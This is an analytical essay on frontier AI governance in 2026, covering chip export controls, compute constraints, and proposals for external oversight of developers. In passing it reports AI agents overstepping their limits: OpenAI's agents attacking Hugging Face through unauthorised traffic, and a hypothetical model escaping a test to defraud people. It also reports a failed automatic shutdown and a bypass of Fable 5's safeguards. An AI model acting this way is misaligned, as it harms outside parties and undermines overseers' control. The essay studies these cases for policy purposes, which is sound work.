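- Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand need a licence whoever the customer is, with an exception for American-owned companies.

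BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using remote access to evade the existing controls. The legal design is more careful than that of the June letter to Anthropic because it applies to the chips, which are plainly exported goods. The government therefore does not have to argue that a customer using a distant computer is receiving an export.

Moonshot expects the rule to slow its releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company usually leaves six months between major releases, and that this could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot's pace would halve. A developer that slows from 12 points a year to 6 loses six points a year, which the frontier usually gains in about five months. Moonshot would probably put more into each release if it had twice as long, so the real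 loss could be smaller.

This is a forecast, made within days of the rule's start, for a case that may not arise. The rule requires licences but does not forbid every sale, some Chinese companies may obtain chips illegally, and domestic chips may improve. Scarcity also makes developers use compute more efficiently. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs like models with two to three trillion. But compute was already scarce before the rule. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that four days after K3's launch, Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the compute to serve them.

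The US government can therefore affect the pace of AI development, but mostly for companies behind the frontier. Export controls hold those companies back and lengthen the leaders' lead, and a longer lead would let the leaders slow down without losing their place. The administration opposed a slowdown, but its controls have made one less risky. The government has no similar control over American companies at home, which need money but no export licence to buy chips.

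### How much compute explains

A chip supplier's power depends on how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, using results from more than 200 language models built between 2012 and 2023. They found that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, but they still attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement over the period to growth in compute and only 5 to 40 percent to methods. If the same split applied today, a developer whose compute stopped growing would advance by between one and six points a year on Epoch AI's index, instead of 14.

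The split between methods and compute may have changed since 2023. Epoch AI found that the pace of progress at the frontier almost doubled in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived and developers turned to reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that better methods caused the speedup, but reinforcement learning also uses a great deal of compute, so the timing alone can't show how much each contributed.

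Compute and ability are only loosely connected in individual models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25. Grok 4 used more than seven times as many and scored 2.6 points lower, though it came out a month earlier. Half a year after Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than it with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about 1/86 as many. Epoch AI calls the two American estimates speculative, but only an enormous error would reverse the comparison. The ratio may reflect more than Moonshot's own ingenuity, since the company could learn from everything others had published or sold in the meantime.

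Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot credits K3's performance to two changes in how the model handles information internally, which Moonshot says make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, the field as a whole would take between ten and eleven months to make such a gain. K2 came out a year before K3, so the improvement was in line with the historical average. It was good engineering, but it does not show that Moonshot had found a way to do without chips.

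Methods and compute also depend on each other. Researchers need chips to find out which ideas work, so a company with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined. The Chinese companies have been months behind, rather than the years you would expect if compute decided everything. Having less compute therefore slows a developer by much less than the difference in spending suggests, at least while there is a leader to learn from.

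### Long contracts, debt and local votes

American developers do not face export controls, but they must pay for their compute, and most must commit to buying it long before they know what they will use it for. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that much of the $517 billion in agreements that The Information attributes to Anthropic commits it years ahead. The figure is an upper estimate. As an illustration, if the whole amount fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $52 billion a year, or $1 billion a week, whether or not it trained new models.

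The contracts commit developers to paying for chips but not to using them in any particular way, so a developer that trained less could use more of its chips to sell its existing models. Customers might not want those models if a rival offered a better one, so the commitments make it harder for a developer to slow down alone than to slow down together with its rivals.

Investors can also make delays expensive for AI companies before anyone refuses to lend or invest. In late June, after the government had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the news "hugely bearish" in a text message to Axios. If government delays lower investors' expectations and they value AI companies less, the companies raise less money for each share they sell and can buy fewer chips with it. A voluntary slowdown could have the same result.

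Much of the building relies on debt, which also gives lenders some influence. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to the risks in the financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies alone were on course to sell more than $300 billion of bonds that year. If lenders lost confidence, compute would become scarcer for every developer at once. This would slow them all without an agreement between rivals, so antitrust law would not prevent it. But the timing would be unrelated to any danger from AI, and the slowdown would hurt the weakest companies most and perhaps reduce their spending on safety.

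Local communities have the most direct power to refuse, since a data centre needs a site and usually a permit. On 3 November voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry lost nearly all of them. The objections concerned electricity bills, water and air pollution. A town's refusal applies only to its own land, and the developer can build in the next county or rent space from someone who already has a permit. The refusal therefore delays the developer and adds expense but does not block any particular model. Enough refusals could make sites scarce across the country, but the effect would come years later, because the chips that trained the models of 2026 were already running when people voted.

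### Whether any of this has slowed a frontier model

No public evidence links the delay of any particular American frontier model to a chip shortage, a lender's refusal or a local vote. The documented delays had other causes. According to Parrack, OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, its own pauses and a release it cancelled over safety concerns. The government also held back GPT-5.6 for twelve days. The clearest case of an input delaying a model is GLM-5.5, a Chinese model that was unlikely to lead the frontier.

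Inputs may still affect the frontier. The effect of a compute shortage is harder to see than a building delayed by a missing permit, because researchers run the experiments they have chips for and nobody announces the models that more chips would have made possible. OpenAI expects limited compute to hold back its automated research. Suppliers and investors may well have continually kept the frontier below where it would otherwise be, by an amount that nobody can observe.

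But a limit of this kind works in one direction only. Let *c* be the fastest pace that a company's chips and money allow, and *d* the pace it would choose if it had as much of both as it wanted. Its actual pace is the smaller of the two:

pace = min(*c*, *d*)

If the supply of inputs allows 14 points a year (*c*) and the company would choose 20 (*d*), supply sets the pace, and the objection to Sacks is correct. If the company then decides that 7 points a year is safer, its decision sets the pace. Suppliers can make that choice expensive, but they can't make the company go faster. Cutting the supply to 10 points a year would slow the company in the first case but change nothing in the second.

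The limit also doesn't determine which capabilities developers pursue. The same thousand chips can train a model to find flaws in software, fold proteins or refuse dangerous requests, and the chip maker, the bank and the planning board don't usually ask which. Moonshot's chip shortage affected how many customers it could serve, but the company still chose to publish K3's weights and decided how strong to make the model's safeguards.

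Owners are the main exception, because they can influence the decision as well as the budget. A board that thinks a pause is too costly can replace the chief executive who ordered it, and a public listing would give Anthropic more shareholders with an interest in speed. A supplier could also attach conditions to its chips, such as safety tests or a limit on the largest training runs. To do this, the supplier would have to know what its customer was training and be willing to lose the sale to a competitor with fewer conditions.

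## What the cases imply for external oversight

Frontier developers decide for themselves what to train, and they can slow down or stop without asking anyone. Some people conclude that the law may not need to intervene if developers are able to act responsibly on their own. Others conclude that an outside body may need the power to stop a developer that acts irresponsibly, if none has it already.

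### What each conclusion has to assume

The administration leans towards leaving AI developers alone. On 29 September the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center takes the opposite view, arguing that developers are making unsafe decisions while the American people bear the costs (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

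Companies' freedom to set the capability frontier does not by itself show whether external oversight is justified, because they can use that freedom either to stop or to carry on. The case against oversight also requires that companies have good enough reasons to be careful, that outsiders suffer little harm that the companies would not pay for, and that regulators be likely to make matters worse. The case for oversight requires the opposite on each point.

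The events of 2026 give mixed evidence on all three. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and OpenAI paused its training, so companies sometimes hold back. But according to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack harmed a company that had no part in OpenAI's tests. As for competence, American and British officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Amazon's researchers found a way past them within days. If the finding was minor, as Anthropic considered it, the officials' mistake was to overreact to it.

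A rough calculation shows how the three assumptions interact. Suppose that one new model in 50 would cause $500 billion of harm if its developer released it, which makes the expected harm $10 billion per model. Suppose also that an approval process costs $3 billion per model, through delays and through safe products that it wrongly blocks. Let *r* be the share of dangerous models that developers would hold back anyway, and *s* the share of the rest that the regulator would catch. Approval is then worth its cost if

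10 × (1 − *r*) × *s* > 3

The table shows how good the regulator must be, for this level of harm and for one ten times as large.

| Dangerous models that developers hold back themselves | Share of the rest the regulator must catch, if the harm is $500 billion | The same, if the harm is $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 3% |
| Half | 60% | 6% |
| 70% | 100% | 10% |

These figures are invented, but they show why people who agree about what happened in 2026 can disagree about oversight. Someone who trusts the companies and expects moderate harm would support requiring approval only if the regulator were nearly perfect, while someone who fears a catastrophe would support it even if the regulator were poor.

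The companies have several times delayed or withheld a release, so *r* is probably well above zero at that stage. There is less evidence of restraint over internal use, which Anthropic and OpenAI both began on their own authority. The value of an oversight proposal therefore depends partly on which stage it covers.

| Proposal | Stages it reaches | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on the model of aviation | Mainly release | Block or reverse a release |
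| Liability | Any stage, once harm has occurred | Claim damages |
| Audits under the Joint Commitment | Training and release | Report to the company's board |
| Regulation of the company | Potentially all | Depends on the rules chosen |
| Opt-in private oversight | Potentially all | Withdraw legal protection |
| An outside supervisor | Large training runs, release, agents leaving a closed environment | Stop the action |
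| International pacing | Training and automated research | Verify limits and respond to breaches |

### Testing models like aircraft

In June 2026, three months before he called for pacing, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Anthropic had until then supported laws that only required disclosure, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and early rules might have missed the important ones. Amodei had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety framework, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95 percent of the compliance work. He thought Mythos Preview had settled the question of whether the risks were real. His plan works as follows:

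1. A qualified third party tests every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
2. If the results show an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government can block the release or reverse it.
3. The testers belong either to a government agency or to private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
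4. Developers protect their weights from theft and promptly report safety incidents.

Other developers want less external oversight. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five companies. Google proposes an industry-funded body supervised by the government. Developers would certify their own models to it before releasing anything significantly more capable. OpenAI would build up CAISI, the government's existing institute for testing AI, but does not address whether it should be able to halt a release. Microsoft went furthest when it proposed licences in 2023 both for deploying a model and for the data centres that train it. Meta rejects review before release but offers to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Meta's offer would let officials see a model earlier than Anthropic's plan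 does, but would give them no power to stop it.

The comparison with aircraft fails for internal use. A prototype aircraft carries no passengers and does not design its successor, whereas a model can do a great deal of work before release. Amodei's fourth test is meant to detect automated research, but the government's power applies to deployment. Unless the law counts internal use as deployment, a developer whose model failed that test could lose the right to sell it but keep using it for research.

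Approval can also create queues. GovAI counted 375 releases by four companies over eight years, or about 47 a year. A team that spends 30 days on each model can review 12 a year, so four teams would barely keep up, and one difficult case would delay the rest. A compute threshold would exempt many smaller models from review, and private testers could add staff faster than a government agency. The law could set a deadline, but it would have to specify what happens when the testers miss it. If the model can go on sale automatically, developers gain from slow reviews. If it stays blocked, an understaffed agency can stop an entire industry.

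Meta's main objection is that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month." This is doubtful, because a review that always took a month would delay every release equally, without lengthening the time between releases. The country would lose one month of its lead in total, and Chinese developers were probably six to nine months behind in late November. The developer could also keep using the model internally during the review. Meta's objection would be stronger if reviews grew longer with each generation of models, or if foreign rivals won customers during the wait and kept them.

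### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Critics of Amodei's September essay suspected that Anthropic wanted rules that would protect it from competitors, and the same suspicion applies to his June plan. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry comes to control the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

Compliance costs could cause this. A cost of $20 million a year would take 2 percent of a $1 billion research budget but 40 percent of a $50 million one. Amodei's compute threshold would exempt small developers only until they trained a model large enough to compete with the leaders. Developers' influence over the text of legislation could also cause this. Amodei announced substantial financial backing for Anthropic's legislative proposals, and lawmakers depend on the developers for much of what they know about frontier models.

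Meta and Google oppose a government veto. If requiring approval reliably protected established companies, we would expect both to support it, so their opposition counts against the idea that the whole industry is seeking protection. Anthropic may still be seeking it, since a rule that keeps companies in their current order helps the leader more than those behind it.

Experience in 2026 also shows that avoiding legislation does not prevent capture. Under the government's unpublished review framework, large companies knew the rules and most open-source developers did not. A statute would at least make the criteria public and let companies appeal. Anthropic's plan limits the government's veto to the four named risks and calls for protection against political favouritism. Pielemeier and colleagues find that it is the most detailed of the five on keeping assessors independent, including by assigning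 them to companies at random. These safeguards would make capture harder whatever Anthropic's motives, provided Congress does not let the company write the final text.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability avoids both queues and political vetoes. A court does not have to predict which models are dangerous, because it examines a harm that has already happened. Liability also has supporters on both sides of American politics, including Sacks and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden.

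*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the most detailed case against relying on tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, which Ball calls America's current default for governing frontier AI. He accepts that a developer should be liable when its own model causes harm, for example by escaping from a test and defrauding people. The attack on Hugging Face resembles this example and has led to a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. Duball reports that the plaintiffs argue OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. A lawsuit like this can cover harm that a model causes during testing, which a review before release would miss.

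Ball objects to holding developers liable for what customers do with a model. The victim of a telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks AI will be a similarly basic technology. Courts usually ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, but almost any harm is foreseeable from a product that can reason about anything. He imagines an ape finding a spring whose water gives human intelligence to any ape that drinks it. Nobody would sell the water if the seller were liable for everything its drinkers ever did.

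One weakness of the comparison with telephones is that a telephone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an ordinary one, whereas developers already monitor requests and refuse many dangerous ones. Anthropic's new classifier blocked more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. When a company can prevent a harm cheaply and the victim can't prevent it at all, there is a good argument for making the company pay. Ball's objection is stronger for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor use after publication and no amount of care would fully protect them from lawsuits.

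His practical objections apply more widely. Victims receive only about half of the money that tort cases pay out, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Lawyers tend to sue the richest company involved, not the most culpable. Judges and juries without special expertise would set the first standards for AI, in whatever cases reached them first. Anthropic warned investors before its public offering that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A developer that can't predict which precautions would satisfy a court has less reason to pay for any of them.

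The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier. It applies to products newly placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

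The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Only individuals can claim compensation, not companies, and only for products that a manufacturer has put on the market or into service. Either limit would have prevented Hugging Face from using it against OpenAI. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often do not understand why a model behaves as it does.

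Liability also does not limit the pace of development. A court can connect a particular injury to a particular model, but nobody can sue a company for helping to move the whole frontier too quickly. And the threat of damages weakens once the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay, as the earlier calculation of a company's losses showed.

### Audits and the Joint Commitment

The accord that the White House arranged in September relies on auditors instead of courts. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it along with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. Each company promises four layers of control:

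1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

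The Commitment covers training, so it applies to more of the development process than a test before release does. But the auditor checks only whether the controls work as the company intended, so a developer with modest controls that work perfectly would pass.

The Commitment also has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse. Duball points out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which usually acts when a company breaks its promises to the public. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the document as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

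Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Commitment does not define an auditor's qualifications, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them, or agree to examine only the parts likely to pass. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the Commitment.

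Who chooses the auditor matters because a company that makes the choice itself can also choose which result to report. Suppose each auditor independently has a 70 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. If the company privately consults three and keeps only the most favourable report, the flaw comes to light only when all three find it, which happens 34 percent of the time. Assigning one of the same auditors at random would bring the chance back to 70 percent.

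The evaluators that Anthropic invited in September can see far more than an ordinary auditor, but they depend on the company for their access and have no power over its decisions. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether the arrangement will provide meaningful oversight.

Companies signed two further sets of promises that autumn. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and promised to build shutdown mechanisms, though the French group CeSIA thought the promises lacked means of enforcement. In early December, several leading developers accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) describes the negotiations. Employees and journalists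 can hold a company to a public promise, but such promises do not help companies trust that their rivals will slow down, which is the assurance developers said they lacked.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most proposals use the amount of compute that went into a model to decide whether a legal duty applies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the duty should depend on the developer instead. As an illustration, it suggests covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI.

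OpenAI's first reasoning models show a problem with using training compute to decide which models to regulate. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That September, shortly before the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and programming. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because a company could avoid regulation by not testing for them.

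Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A regulator can approve a drug once, because the pill does not change after the manufacturer ships it. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI developer likewise changes its models often, runs them continuously and can put many people at risk through a single security weakness.

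Of the proposals, this one deals most directly with internal use. It could require covered developers to report regularly on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the systems they are training, storing or using, whether or not they planned to release them. The rules could also cover how developers protect research secrets and screen staff, neither of which is a property of a model. Under a reporting rule like this, Anthropic would have had to tell the government about Mythos Preview's abilities while only its own staff were using the model.

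Triggering oversight by company rather than by model also makes better use of scarce government expertise. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so officials could get to know each one well instead of judging hundreds of models. New York's law already works partly this way, since it applies only to developers above a certain revenue.

A developer might try to avoid the rules by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. A harder problem is that dangerous abilities spread to developers below the threshold or outside the country. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a network, and American supervision of OpenAI would not have prevented that. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer for models behind the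 frontier.

They also leave open what a covered company would have to do, which could range from publishing information to the licensing and constant inspection that nuclear power plants face. Their argument settles which companies the law should cover, but not whether anyone outside a company should be able to stop it.

### Private regulators that developers choose to join

Ball's alternative to liability for misuse would make oversight voluntary but give developers a reason to accept it. A government commission would license several private regulators. If a developer chose to join one, met its safety and security standards, and underwent an annual audit, nobody could sue it in tort over a customer's misuse of its model. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and it would remain liable for harm caused by its own use of a model.

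Private regulators would compete on cost and methods, and Ball expects them to adopt AI tools faster than a government agency could, which is his answer to weak state expertise. Competition could also lead developers to pick the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, the commission can revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer under that regulator immediately loses its protection. Careful developers therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator that tolerates careless developers. But if most of the industry used the same regulator, the commission might hesitate to expose so many developers to lawsuits at once.

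Whether developers would join depends on how much they expect lawsuits to cost them. Suppose meeting the standards costs a developer $50 million a year. If it expects lawsuits over misuse to cost $200 million a year, it joins. If courts reject most such claims and it expects to pay $20 million, it stays out. The scheme therefore works only where developers already expect substantial liability, and a legislature that limited their liability without requiring anything in return would remove the reason to join.

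The bargain would also stop victims from claiming compensation from a certified developer for most kinds of misuse. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million. Developers could then still be sued over disasters, but they may be unable to pay damages that large.

### An outsider who can stop a training run

None of these plans necessarily lets an outsider stop a developer from building a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing a supervisor with that power inside each frontier developer. The supervisor would have an employee's access and be funded from a pool shared by all participating companies. The supervisor could stop a developer from starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, or letting agents operate outside a closed environment. Anthropic's evaluators have that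 access, but they lack separate funding and the power to stop anything.

The proposal is modelled on bank supervision, in which officials can move from a question to a warning and then to an order. It also includes two reforms that need no outside authority. Developers would name an owner for each important decision and, before acting on it, record who objected. They would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from its agents in May but didn't understand its significance until July. If developers build the next model before questions about the last one are resolved, they accumulate what the proposal calls review debt.

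A company could publish this information on its own, but being the only one to accept an outsider's veto would put it at a disadvantage. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest contracts that take effect only when enough developers have signed. That would provide the assurance the companies lacked in September, but it would also look more like an agreement between competitors, which brings antitrust risk. A company that could lose years of work if ordered to stop might also withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting supervision will eventually need a law.

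A supervisor with the power to stop something may not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but did not use its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor would face the same temptation to wait, and it would depend on the developer's own staff to explain much of what it saw. It would also need a reliable shutdown mechanism, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September.

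### Agreements between countries

An American supervisor has no authority over a developer in Beijing, so fear of losing ground to China is an argument against every national rule that slows development. An international agreement on the pace of development is the only proposal that addresses this problem directly. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic's ideas for cooperation with China include a treaty to slow recursive self-improvement, modeled on SALT, the American and Soviet talks of the 1970s that limited nuclear missiles.

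In February 2026, the American delegation to an AI summit in India rejected global governance in favour of what it called AI sovereignty, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Ball sees no current path to a global system and doubts that anyone could police one without monitoring how every country uses AI. He advises developing domestic rules that other countries could adopt if an opportunity arose.

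Hostile countries have agreed to check on each other before. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to their missile sites. The Soviet Union was no friendlier to the United States than China is now, so distrust alone does not rule out an agreement.

Verification is the harder part. Satellites could count missile silos, and they can find large data centres, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a new model. Inspectors would need access to the machines or to records that a developer could not falsify.

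A limit on compute would also weaken over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months for earlier language models. If that rate still holds, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of eight times as much training after two years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or find a way to measure ability directly. Automated research makes this more urgent, because it could speed up the discovery of better methods without more chips.

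### Watching how people use AI instead

All of these proposals concentrate on developers, whereas Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want to reform institutions. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. A hospital, for example, has to retrain its staff, reorganise its work and decide who is responsible for mistakes before a better model changes how it treats patients. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

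On this view, oversight should focus less on when a model reaches a certain score and more on how banks, hospitals and governments use it and how well they could cope with a failure. Resilience also offers protection that no control over developers can match, because repairing a flaw in a program stops every model from exploiting it, including open-weight models that nobody can recall.

Rules on how AI is used also have problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required companies to assess the risks of AI in any decision with a material effect on someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such a law could burden far more people than one aimed at ten developers. Users are also badly placed to detect a model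 that deceives them, because the tendency to deceive arises during training.

The argument about slow organisational change applies well to jobs, medicine and public services, where people have to adopt a system before it can do much good or harm. It applies less well to other dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although no organisation had adopted them, and if AI systems start to automate AI research, much of the change would take place inside a few companies that are already reorganising their work around it.

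Resilience may also depend on the decisions of frontier developers. Because Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview, its partners in Project Glasswing could use the model to look for flaws before the public had anything like it. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on the first day, attackers would have started looking at the same time.
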